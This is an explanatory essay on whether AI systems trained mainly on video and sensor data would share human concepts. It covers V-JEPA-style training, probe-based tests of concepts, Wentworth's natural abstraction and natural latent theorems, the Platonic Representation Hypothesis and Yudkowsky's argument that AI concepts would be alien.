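# Whether AI systems learning from video and sensory data would share human concepts

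## What it would mean for a video-trained system to share human concepts

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text that people wrote, and they pick up human concepts along with the words. Researchers are also building *video learners*, AI systems that learn mostly from video, other sensor data or the results of their own actions, with little or no text. Whether a video learner would sort the world into the same categories as people do affects how anyone could give it a goal, correct its mistakes or find out what is going on inside it.

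A household robot might learn from many thousands of hours of video how objects and people move. Its owner, about to start cooking, tells it to keep the child safe. She would use "child" for a baby asleep in a sling, a twelve-year-old taller than his grandmother, and a toddler hiding under a blanket with one foot showing. She would use "unsafe" for a pan handle sticking out over the edge of the stove, an open window, and a bottle of bleach, though they look nothing alike. The robot has only long lists of numbers, which a neural network computes from the camera image. Those numbers surely differ between a kitchen with a toddler and an empty one, but it is much less clear that anything in them covers the same cases as "child". "Safe" is harder still, because it depends on what might happen next and which outcomes people mind.

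There are three broad answers. On the convergence view, a video learner would arrive at most of our concepts, because the world has a structure that any good predictor will find. The natural abstraction hypothesis is one version of this view. On the divergence view, it would sort the world in ways that people would not recognise. On the partial-overlap view, physical concepts such as "solid" or "falling" would match ours, but social and evaluative ones such as "promise" or "safe" would not.

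### Representation, concept, ontology, world model

A network turns each input into a list of numbers called a *representation*. These lists are points in the network's *latent space*, where inputs with similar lists lie close together. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 numbers, most of which a robot doesn't need for its tasks. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the latent space as a compression that keeps the structure a task needs and discards irrelevant detail.

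A *concept* is a way of sorting cases that a person or system uses to predict, explain or choose. Someone with the concept "hot" expects a hot pan to burn them, explains a blister by the pan's heat and uses a cloth to pick the pan up. A person or system can have a concept without having a word for it. A dog, for example, can sort people into those who feed it and those who don't. An *ontology* is the full set of concepts a person or system uses to describe the world. A cook's ontology and a chemist's can both describe a kitchen correctly and still have little in common.

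A *world model* is the part of a system that predicts how a scene will change, with or without an action taken in it. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write it as a probability distribution:

$$p_\theta(s_{t+1},\, o_{t+1},\, r_t \mid s_t,\, a_t)$$

Here *s* is an internal summary of the situation at time *t*, *a* the action, *o* the next observation, *r* a reward if there is one, and θ the adjustable weights of the network. Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Oh notes that some reserve it for an explicit model that one can run forward to try out actions, while others apply it to any network whose internal workings capture predictive regularities. Célia Chaboud also notes in *Are World Models set to transform AI?* that the term has no official definition.

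### How a video learner is trained

The most direct method is to predict pixels. Engineers cut a clip into small blocks, hide many of them and have the network fill in the missing colours from the rest. A number called the *loss* measures how far the network's guesses are from the real colours, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. If the engineers hide the last frames instead of scattered blocks, the network learns to predict later frames from earlier ones.

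This method penalises errors in every pixel, so the network uses capacity on detail that nobody needs. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field of grass, in which no system can predict the exact position of each blade.

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an alternative called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Part of the input is still hidden from the network, but the network now predicts the *representation* of the missing part. One round of training for V-JEPA 2, Meta's 2025 video model, works as follows.

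1. The software cuts a clip into blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels across, and drops some of them.
2. An *encoder* turns each remaining block into a list of numbers.
3. A *predictor* takes these lists, together with markers for the positions of the missing blocks, and computes a list for each missing block.
4. A second encoder, the *target encoder*, processes the whole clip. Its lists for the missing blocks serve as the right answers.
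5. The loss adds up the absolute differences between the predicted lists and the right answers, and training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the sum.

As a formula, training minimises

$$\lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y,\, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \rVert_1$$

where *x* is the clip with blocks missing, *y* the whole clip, *E* the encoder, *P* the predictor and Δ the position markers. The letters *sg* stand for "stop gradient": training does not adjust the target encoder to make the predictor's job easier. Its weights are a moving average of the encoder's own recent weights. Without these precautions both encoders could drift towards giving every clip the same list, which would make the prediction perfect and worthless.

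Nothing in this formula refers to a human category. *OmniRAS* (2026), which applies the method to video of robot-assisted surgery, states, "No labels enter at any point." The network can ignore smoke and glinting metal, and its capacity goes to what it can predict, which in surgical video is largely how instruments and anatomy are arranged and how they move. The loss cannot show whether "scissors" emerges as a unit, because the prediction targets come from an encoder that is also changing. According to *OmniRAS*, the loss can fall without the representation becoming more useful, so researchers have to examine the representation by other means.

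*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) revises Meta's method so that the loss also covers the visible blocks and applies at several depths of the encoder. This ties each list of numbers more firmly to a place and a moment in the clip, as TechTalks explains in *Why Meta’s V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026). In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Apple first train an encoder to predict pixels, then freeze it and have a second network predict its representations. Predicting pixels and predicting in latent space are therefore less opposed than the debate between their supporters suggests.

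A system cannot learn what its own movements will do from watching alone, so engineers add the action to the predictor's input. Assran and colleagues froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. The predictor takes the arm's positions and commands, along with representations of the frames so far, and outputs a representation of the next frame. A robot can then predict the results of several movements and choose the movement whose result is closest to a picture of the goal. The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, completed between 65% and 80% of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects. *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) notes that these tests took place in controlled laboratories. Other systems learn from action throughout. Zidan and colleagues cite the Dreamer series, which learned behaviour inside its own predicted futures, and DeepMind's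 MuZero, which learned to predict only the quantities it needed for planning.

Language models and V-JEPA both learn by prediction, and neither has a loss function that specifies concepts, but their training data differ. To continue a sentence about a toddler who reaches for a pan, a language model has to learn when writers use "toddler". Each use records a writer's decision that this case belongs with the others, as does each use of "dangerous", "accident" or "careful", so the training text is already sorted into human categories. A silent clip of the same scene contains the toddler, the pan and the father who moves it away, but only as patches of colour that change over time. Nothing in the clip marks which patches belong together or identifies the father's movement as a response to danger.

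### Three tests of sharing a concept

Researchers cannot ask a system without language what it means by "child". Psychologists face the same difficulty with infants and animals, and the talk abstract *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) proposes applying their methods to AI. The speaker also argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, which is a reason not to infer from one good score that a model has the whole concept. "Sharing a concept" might mean three different things.

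A concept is **decodable** when a simple trained readout can recover it from the system's representation. Researchers freeze the network, show it examples that people have labelled, and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the labels from that representation. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports probe scores for four encoders on three properties that people easily recognise in a clip: whether it runs forwards or backwards, how fast it runs, and which way things move.

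| Encoder | What it learned from | Direction of time | Speed | Direction of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 65.3 | 73.5 | 97.4 |
| ViCLIP | Videos with captions | 56.9 | 70.3 | 97.5 |
| VideoMAE | Hidden pixels | 65.1 | 76.8 | 95.7 |
| V-JEPA | Hidden representations | 80.8 | 81.2 | 98.8 |

Probes can decode the direction of motion from all four encoders, so we learn little about any of them from that test. The direction of time separates them better, with V-JEPA well ahead, where guessing would score 50%. A harder test requires choosing among three speed ratios. The probe on SigLIP scored 36.4%, barely above chance, while the probe on V-JEPA scored 86.7%. V-JEPA, which learned without captions, beats both caption-trained encoders on all three properties. VideoMAE also learned without captions but beats both only on speed, so the absence of captions cannot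 by itself explain V-JEPA's lead.

A good probe score shows that the information needed to apply a human category is present, but not that the system itself groups things that way, because the categories came from the people who labelled the examples. This worry becomes more serious the more a probe can compute. V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3% on Something-Something v2, a standard test of recognising actions in video, with a four-layer probe, which is itself a small network. The same caution applies to *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026), where the classifiers on top of V-JEPA were trained on labelled faces.

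**Same boundaries.** A system and people draw a concept's boundaries in the same place if they classify new and unusual cases alike. Ordinary footage is a poor test because many different rules lead to the same classifications there. People also disagree with each other, for example about whether a seventeen-year-old is a child, so it is fair to expect the system to agree with people only about as often as they agree with each other.

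A concept is **causally used** when changing its internal encoding changes the system's predictions or actions accordingly. To test this, an experimenter edits the numbers that encode the concept and observes the predictor's output.

The kitchen robot could pass the first of these tests and fail the rest. Suppose an engineer trains a probe on clips labelled "child" and "no child", and it gets 97 out of 100 new clips right, so "child" is decodable. But in everyday footage children are short, have large heads for their bodies and walk unsteadily, and a probe that only adds up those features would score just as well. So the engineer films odd cases. The probe misses the toddler under the blanket and the tall twelve-year-old, and it labels a large doll as a child when someone walks it across the floor. She searches the representation for a grouping that does better and finds none. The toddler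 under the blanket lies close to a pile of laundry, for example, so the robot's grouping does not have the same boundaries as the human concept.

Next she takes a clip of an adult at the stove and shifts its representation until the probe's output changes to "child". A person who learned that the figure was a child would expect something different, perhaps a hand reaching for the hot pan, but the robot's forecast does not change. The prediction does not depend on the numbers the probe read, so "child" is not causally used.

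The robot may still predict what happens in the kitchen very well. It might rely on a category like "low, unsteady mover", which includes toddlers and old dogs but not the baby in the sling. Its predictions would depend on this grouping, though no human word covers exactly the same things. An owner who saw only the probe's 97% score would have good reason to trust the robot in a demonstration, but would have no warning about the blanket.

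### Video learners in late 2026

The purest examples come from LeCun and his collaborators. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced V-JEPA, a set of models trained solely by predicting representations, and V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 followed. In October 2026 Wancong Zhang, LeCun and three colleagues presented H-JEPA, which, according to *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo*, stacks several action-conditioned JEPAs so that the higher levels predict further ahead and set sub-goals for the lower ones. LeCun left Meta in late 2025. His new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). It has no product yet, and its co-founder Michael Rabbat described it as still researching and building, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, which cites TechCrunch.

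Most other systems called "world models" also learned from text. *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the model family of that name, describes joint training on language, images, video, audio and action. The models' image encoder had already learned to match pictures with words, and one of their training tasks is to generate video from a written description. Human judgement also informs their training on physics, which uses 13,500 graded answers about generated videos, on topics such as plausible motion and physical common sense, and another 3,400 videos rated from 1 to 5 for how well they obey physical laws. If Cosmos 3 turns out to share our idea of what is physically possible, nobody can say how much of that came from watching video.

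The autumn releases follow the same pattern. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a model pretrained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports that PAN 2, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, takes a scene and a written description of an action and generates video of what may happen next. Most of the pretraining data for NVIDIA's robot model GR00T 2 is first-person video of people, some 403,000 of over 430,000 hours according to 钛媒体's round-up of the November releases, *世界模型变天了*. But NVIDIA started GR00T 2 from a Cosmos video model, so it probably inherits whatever Cosmos learned from captions. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, also from November, is a vision-language-action model, so language is part of its design.

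Commercial pressure favours systems that combine language with video and sensory data. Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable 5.2 succeeded in 64.9% of trials on a simulated two-armed robot, 钛媒体 reports, against 27.6% for its predecessor, and Anthropic says this beats most systems built specially for robot control. A company that wants a useful household robot has little reason to leave language out. Even Ponce, who is sympathetic to LeCun's approach, expects users to specify tasks with photographs and possibly a few commands in natural language. Few firms may therefore sell systems trained only on video. Whether such systems would share human concepts still matters for the mixed ones, since a robot with a language component may plan and predict in a part of the network that language training shaped very little.

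V-JEPA 2's video pretraining used no text or labels, but people still chose the clips. Two video collections made for recognising actions, together with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, supplied 49% of the training mix by sampling weight. Another 19% came from YouTube scenes that Assran and colleagues selected for their resemblance to collections of human actions, which improved average test scores by 1.4 points. Much of the rest was tutorial video, in which someone points the camera at what viewers should notice. Where V-JEPA 2's representation matches human categories, the match may be partly due to how people filmed and selected the footage.

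## The case that such systems would converge on human concepts

The best-known argument for convergence is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth set out in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). Wentworth is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He starts by observing that people care about trees, cars and other people, but hardly anyone cares about the quantum fields that physics uses to describe a tree. Someone who wants an AI system to protect trees therefore needs to describe what a tree is in a way that a different kind of mind could also use.

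An *abstraction*, in Wentworth's sense, is a summary of some part of the world that leaves out most of the detail. His hypothesis has three parts:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
- **Convergence:** many kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries.
- **Human compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

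One of the three parts can be true while another is false. The world might allow short summaries that only some minds discover. Or every capable mind might discover these summaries, while people also rely on many other concepts. Wentworth's reasons for expecting a video learner to share our concept "child" apply only if all three parts hold for that concept.

### Information at a distance

In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth uses a water bottle as an example. The bottle consists of an enormous number of particles, but six numbers describe its position and orientation in the room, three for each. A hinged lid adds a few more.

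The reduction is just as large for video. Suppose the bottle covers 9,000 pixels of each frame. With three colour values per pixel and 30 frames per second, that makes 810,000 numbers a second, and nearly all of them change when someone picks the bottle up and tilts it. But anyone who knows the bottle's shape and colouring, the lighting and the position of the camera can calculate those pixels from six numbers per frame, or 180 a second, which give the bottle's position and orientation. To predict the next few frames, they need six more numbers for how fast the bottle is moving and turning.

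Wentworth calls what such a summary contains *information at a distance*, where the distance can be in space or time. Whether a glass across the table falls over depends on where the bottle goes, but not on the vibration of one molecule in the bottle's wall. Noise along the way swamps nearly all such details.

Chaos has the same effect. Each collision between billiard balls roughly doubles any error in a ball's angle, Wentworth says in the interview. At that rate, an error of a millionth of a degree grows to more than 30 degrees after 25 collisions, so even a very precise measurement of the starting positions soon becomes useless. If the balls bounce without friction, their number and total energy stay the same, so a summary that is still useful later will include both.

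Wentworth's *telephone theorem* makes part of this exact. Imagine a chain of situations in which each depends only on the one before, as in the party game where each player whispers a message to the next. Let $I(X_0; X_t)$ be the amount of information that stage *t* carries about the start. It can never rise along the chain:

$$I(X_0;X_1) \;\ge\; I(X_0;X_2) \;\ge\; I(X_0;X_3) \;\ge\; \dots \;\ge\; 0$$

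Because the amount cannot fall below zero, it has to level off somewhere. The information that remains then passes from one stage to the next with almost no loss, so only information that is preserved almost perfectly along the way matters very far away.

In 2023 three alignment researchers, who had written out a full proof of this theorem, published a critique of Wentworth's programme. They pointed out that the theorem describes an infinite limit, whereas the concepts people care about work at moderate distances. The speed of a turning gear matters to someone standing next to the machine, but not to someone in another galaxy. The theorem also doesn't show that the surviving information has a short summary, which is the abstractability claim. Wentworth accepted both points and admitted that he had gone too far in calling the short-summary claim practically proven. He added later that moderate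 distances had turned out harder to handle than he expected.

### Two conditions on a natural latent

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) does not need the infinite limit used in Wentworth's earlier work. It starts from *latent variables*, quantities that are not observed directly but that a model uses to explain its observations. For example, the temperature of a gas is a latent variable if you can observe only how the molecules move. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of what a system observes, such as two patches of a video frame, and let Λ be a latent variable. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

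The first is **mediation**. Once you know Λ, neither part tells you anything more about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The second is **redundancy**. You can work out Λ from either part alone:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

Here *H* is the conditional entropy, the bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after seeing the part in question. In practice both conditions hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell allow a small error in each, also measured in bits.

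The bottle's position and orientation come close to meeting both conditions. You can tell how the bottle is standing from either its lower or upper half alone. Once you know this, along with the bottle's shape and colouring, a closer look at the lower half won't help you predict the upper half.

To illustrate the two conditions, suppose a bent coin lands heads 62% of the time, and neither Alice nor Bob knows this. Alice watches 1,000 flips, counts 627 heads, and estimates the bias at 0.627. Bob watches a different 1,000, counts 611 heads, and estimates it at 0.611. Their estimates are close even though their sequences will match in only about 53% of places, barely more than the 50% expected with a fair coin.

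They agree so closely because chance errors largely cancel over many flips. The typical error in the share of heads is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

so about 95 times out of 100 an observer's estimate will fall within 0.03 of the true bias. With a million flips each, the typical error would be about 0.0005.

The bias meets the mediation condition exactly. Before Alice knows the bias, her flips help her predict Bob's, because a run of heads suggests a coin that favours heads. If someone tells her the bias is 0.62, her flips no longer help her predict his. The redundancy condition holds only roughly, because neither of them can recover the bias to many decimal places.

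Wentworth and Lorell calculate an error of this kind for a cruder quantity, the median of a batch, which shows whether most of the flips came up heads. They assume that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Before seeing any flips, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about the median. After seeing only the other batch of 1,000 flips, the observer has an average of 0.058 bits left. Nearly all of this remaining uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, for which the majority in a batch is hard to predict.

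The median is easy to recover from either batch of flips, but it isn't a natural latent because it doesn't capture everything the batches share. If both have a majority of heads, they might both be near 60% heads or both near 95%. The coin's bias captures everything they share but is harder to recover. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth would make it easier to recover but leave some of the connection between the batches unexplained. Both conditions also depend on having enough data, since nobody can estimate a bias from one flip or a bottle's orientation from one pixel.

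### Translation between two minds

The main theorem concerns two agents who have different latent variables for the same observations. Its core argument is easiest to follow when there are no errors. Suppose *R* is a redundant quantity, meaning that one can calculate it from either part of the observations, so $R = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. Suppose *M* is any variable that mediates between the parts, meaning that they are independent given *M*. Then $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are also independent given *M*. Since both equal *R*, *R* is independent of itself given *M*. This is possible only if *R* has a single value for each value of *M*, so *M* determines *R*.

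When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty left in *R* is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In the coin example, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the median.

Suppose that Alice has a natural latent and Bob has any latent that mediates. Alice's latent is redundant, so Bob's determines it. This means a rule exists that converts his latent into hers, however strangely he organises his model. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the raw data $X_1$ as his latent, because $X_1$ trivially mediates between itself and $X_2$, or he could equally use $X_2$. The guarantee must cover both choices, so it must be possible to calculate Alice's latent from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

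The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, that they both divide the world into these two parts, and that Bob's latent accounts for the whole connection between the parts. It applies to a person and a video learner only if they meet all three assumptions.

The last assumption is the easiest to meet. If a network can perfectly predict a hidden part of a clip from its representation of the visible part, it meets the assumption, because nothing else in the visible part could improve the prediction. But V-JEPA may ignore whatever its target encoder leaves out, so for such a system the theorem could cover only what the encoder retains.

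Different sensors are a problem for the first assumption. A person in a kitchen can hear the pan and feel the heat, while a robot may have only a camera. The theorem lets Alice and Bob disagree about further observations as long as they agree about $X_1$ and $X_2$, but we still have to specify what $X_1$ and $X_2$ are. If they are the pixels of two frames, a person and a robot can watch the same frames, but no person predicts pixel values, so we can't compare their predictions. If they are facts about the kitchen, such as where the bottle is now and where it will be in a second, then a camera, a pair of eyes and a bat's sonar could all support the same predictions. But this assumes that each system already has the bottle's position among its variables, which is part of what we wanted to show.

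This is a minor problem for the concept of a bottle, because almost any sensor good enough to guide movement will reveal where solid things are. It is more serious for "dangerous" or "promise", which have no obvious counterpart in sensor readings. The theorem also requires the two agents to make identical predictions. Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but not for small differences between the agents' predictions. So the theorem is most relevant to a future video learner that predicts everyday events about as well as people do.

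The 2023 critics also objected to the second assumption, a shared way of dividing up the world. They imagined two particles that are always on the same side of some point, either left or right. If the variables are the two positions, either one reveals which side the particles are on, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could just as well describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Then only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

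Wentworth replied that physics favours dividing the world by location, because things interact with what is near them and no animal's senses combine five distant places into a single signal. The critics were not convinced, since physicists accept centres of mass, which also combine separate places. Wentworth's answer seems good enough for systems that learn from video, because engineers build this division into them. V-JEPA 2 receives a clip in blocks of neighbouring pixels, and the human retina also responds to light place by place.

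Another objection is that the theorem guarantees only that a translation rule exists, and the rule may be too hard to compute. Cryptographers use functions that scramble a message without losing any of it, yet nobody can unscramble the result in a reasonable time. A robot could store the bottle's position in this form and satisfy the theorem, but the position would not be decodable. A hard drive holding the raw video also satisfies the theorem, but nobody would say it has the concept of a bottle. Wentworth fully agreed with this objection and said in 2023 that it had become his main line of work. The 2025 theorems still deal only with what information is present.

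### Why a learner would find these summaries

A system could hold the information in any form, so the convergence claim needs a reason why training would favour the natural summaries. Wentworth and Lorell offer one as a suggestion. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between two parts of the world. A system that has to predict one part from the other, with limited room for passing information between them, should therefore tend to use the natural latent as an intermediate step.

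Training on video with blocks missing fits this description well. If only the lower half of a bottle is visible, the bottle's orientation is the most compact useful information to pass on for predicting the upper half. By contrast, the exact position of one blade of grass, which V-JEPA need not predict, helps little in predicting anything else. The argument is therefore stronger for physical objects in video than for minds in general.

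This argument still describes only a tendency. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth himself gives the counterexample of a system that encrypts everything on the way in, decrypts it on the way out and still behaves perfectly. He expects training to avoid such solutions because it favours strategies that keep working when the data or the network's weights change a little. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentions a finding that may support this. Neural networks can memorise images of random pixels with random labels, but doing so takes them longer than learning to classify real photographs. When Filan asked which kinds of agent would converge, Wentworth said that his mathematics did not yet address this.

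Another part of the argument comes from how children learn words. If a picture is a million bits, there are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to divide all possible pictures into apples and everything else, and a learner who had to rule out the wrong ones by example would need about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ examples. Babies need only one or two. They must already have a short list of things a word might mean, and Wentworth thinks the list comes from the structure of the world. But babies also have very similar brains, so some of the list may come from evolution. The speed of word learning is good evidence that people share a list, but weaker evidence that a network trained on video would share it.

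Wentworth adds that natural abstractions are discrete, with few intermediate cases between them. In the discussion below *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he says that a mind may or may not use the concept of a tree, but it will not find another natural concept that is only slightly different. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but they would acquire the usual one after seeing some. On this account, the world determines the set of natural concepts, and a mind's needs and surroundings determine which of them it acquires.

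If Wentworth is right, a rough indication would be enough to point a robot at the right concept, because there would be no similar concepts to confuse it with. One commenter in that discussion doubted this and proposed a weaker version. There may be many useful ways to summarise the same thing, as rival schools in science suggest, but few enough that a capable system would have ours among its own. The engineer with the kitchen robot can then hope that some grouping in its representation corresponds to "child", but she would still have to find it and check it, because the first promising candidate might be wrong.

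Concepts can be discrete without having sharp borders. Wentworth thinks of a concept as a cluster of similar things, which can have a definite centre and spread even if cases at the edge are unclear. When Filan asks whether a whale is a fish, Wentworth answers that whales belong partly to the fish cluster and partly to the mammal cluster. They have a fish's body shape but a mammal's genes and metabolism, which are what biologists mostly study. So a video learner and a person could disagree about whales or seventeen-year-olds without refuting the hypothesis. But a system with the concept of a child should be able to work out that a toddler is under a blanket, because she is a typical child who happens to be hard to see on camera.

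There are few direct tests of these claims. Wentworth's first test used a randomly generated network of variables with linear links between them. He took two distant regions of 110 variables each and found that three to ten numbers, depending on how one counts, described the connection between them. This supports abstractability for that kind of network. It doesn't test human compatibility, since nobody has everyday concepts for the parts of a random network.

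He also proposed a test closer to video, which involves simulating solid or flexible objects in fine detail, calculating how each small change at the start affects the end, and checking whether the strongest patterns in the result correspond to whole objects. A volunteer tried this with a simple particle simulation, but the calculated effects grew without limit, and neither he nor Wentworth could tell whether the cause was microscopic chaos or a programming error. The 2023 critics were worried that no major experiment had appeared almost two years after a project set out to test the hypothesis. Wentworth replied that he was trying to find the right answers quickly and ran experiments when they helped. Few people have been available to run more. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of an overview of AI safety research, estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work in the area.

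### Human concepts and human values

Human compatibility is most plausible for objects and materials. Wentworth's theory does not account well for even some ordinary concepts, such as number. You can't recover "three" from any one of three unrelated objects on a floor, so the concept fails the theory's redundancy condition. Wentworth concedes in the interview that his framework handles mathematical concepts badly, although he regards them as obviously natural, and he hopes a more general version will cover them.

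Concepts that come from human life raise a different doubt. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* contrasts "tree", which depends mainly on trees, with "justice", which may depend on human social instincts produced by a long and partly accidental evolutionary history. A system that never had those instincts would then have no reason to reconstruct them. The commenter also suggests, and Wentworth agrees, that such a concept could still become natural if enough influential agents act on it, because it would then help to predict what happens far away. For instance, a promise may lead someone to drive across town three days later, so a system that has to predict people's movements would benefit from representing promises. It is harder to say whether a video learner sees enough of a promise to form the concept, since promises usually consist of words.

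Wentworth distinguishes the things people value, such as children, trees and friends, from human values themselves. He once estimated a probability of about 70% that the hypothesis is true and that the things people value are natural abstractions, and he later raised this to at least 85%. Both figures are his personal judgement rather than the result of a calculation. He is less sure that human values are a natural abstraction in their own right, because values differ so much between distant cultures.

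If he is right on both counts, the kitchen robot might well learn what a child, a pan and a burn are. It could predict that a four-year-old who helps with the cooking has some chance of burning a finger. But it might lack the concepts to tell whether the owner thinks teaching the child to cook is worth that risk, because the answer depends on her values.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

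In 2024 the machine-learning researchers Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed a similar view, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks trained on different data and for different tasks converge on one statistical model of reality as they improve. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we perceive is only a shadow of a reality behind it. On this view, a photograph of a kitchen and a written description of it are two shadows of the same kitchen, and good models of either would come to represent that kitchen.

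The case for it has three steps, each of which reduces the number of representations a network could end up with.

1. **More tasks.** A representation that is good enough for one task may fail at the next. To tell kitchens from gardens, a network can rely on colour. If it also has to predict what will fall, what will break and where a person will walk next, colour is no longer enough, and far fewer representations will do for everything at once.
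2. **Larger models.** A small network may be unable to express the best representation and settle for an approximation, and different small networks may settle for different ones. Larger networks can get closer to the best, and therefore closer to each other.
3. **A bias to simple solutions.** Where several representations would still do equally well, training tends to find a simple one, which rules out many of the rest.

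Video prediction fits the first step because predicting varied clips involves solving many different problems, even if the engineers specify only one loss. The third step is less secure because what counts as simple depends on the network's design and training method, so two very different designs could favour different solutions. A later section covers measurements of how far existing models converge.

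The hypothesis concerns the overall arrangement of a representation, meaning which inputs lie close together and which lie far apart, whereas Wentworth's concerns individual concepts. Two video learners might agree almost perfectly on the arrangement and both group toddlers with old dogs as low, unsteady movers. They would then have converged with each other without sharing our concept of a child.

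The second step could count against convergence on *human* concepts. If small networks learn approximations that larger ones replace, then human concepts may themselves be the approximations of a brain with limited capacity. A much larger system's concepts could resemble ours at one stage and later diverge from them. Wentworth expects people to be able to learn most of the unfamiliar concepts that AI systems develop, much as the islanders learn about snow. He makes an exception for systems with so much computing power that some of their concepts would not fit into a human brain.

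## The case that their concepts would be alien

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of the view that AI concepts would diverge from ours. His 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, *AGI Ruin*, claims that an AI does not build its thoughts from human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, a language model trained on human text. If such a model has alien concepts, one trained on video is even more likely to have them.

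The claim now looks too strong when applied to language models. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that current systems have to understand what people mean by "honesty" or "helpfulness" early in their training. But they get this understanding from text, so it is weak evidence about a system that learned from silent video.

Yudkowsky gave a more moderate version in a reply to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). He expects some overlap in concepts that only serve to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about what can be done with things, and the least in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own makeup. His example is "easy to understand". A system without anything like effort might instead sort problems by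 which of seven kinds of method work on them. He also considers human values heavily reflective.

This comes close to the partial-overlap view. Wentworth thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is right about AI concepts. Yudkowsky suspects that they disagree more about whether anyone can reliably train an AI towards an intended goal, even if it has the right concept.

The argument for alien concepts rests on four premises:

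1. Which summaries are useful depends on the learner's senses, timescale, body and needs.
2. Many ways of sorting cases fit the same data.
3. A learner with more memory and computing power than a person may find finer summaries that replace ours.
4. Small differences at the edges of a concept matter once a capable system pursues a goal that depends on it.

### Senses, bodies and needs

In *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934), the biologist Jakob von Uexküll describes a female tick waiting at the tip of a twig. She has no eyes and finds her way up with light-sensitive skin. When she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, she lets go. If she lands on something warm, she searches for a hairless spot and drinks, but if it is cold, she climbs back up.

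Von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as an animal perceives it and acts on it. In a later translation, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, he describes it as a piece cut out of the animal's surroundings. The tick, for example, picks out butyric acid much as a gourmet picks the raisins out of a cake.

In a meadow, the way a tick sorts things closely matches our concept "mammal". But in experiments with artificial membranes, a tick that has pierced the membrane will drink any fluid of the right temperature. The tick's category meets its needs but has different boundaries from ours.

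Von Uexküll's account of the tick's senses was incomplete. He described the tick as noticing warmth only after landing, but Carr and Salgado (2019), in *Ticks home in on body heat*, found that two species can locate a person from several metres away by radiant heat. People can easily underestimate what another creature senses, and they could make the same mistake about a video learner.

Defenders of convergence reply that different senses carry information about the same objects, so with enough data a learner will find those objects whichever sense it starts from. Their view is consistent with studies of the weakly electric fish *Gnathonemus petersii*, which gives off electric pulses and senses how nearby things distort the field. *The Mormyrid Optic Tectum Is a Topographic Interface for Active Electrolocation* reports that fish trained to tell apart objects of equal volume but different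 shape, using either sight or the electric sense alone, then recognised them with the other sense. According to *Scene analysis in the natural environment*, the fish also recognise a shape whether it is metal or plastic, and tell large objects from small ones at any distance. *Electrosensory capture during multisensory discrimination of nearby objects* explains that they can tell whether a thing is animate by sensing its resistance and capacitance, so they draw a distinction that people also draw, but through a sense that people lack.

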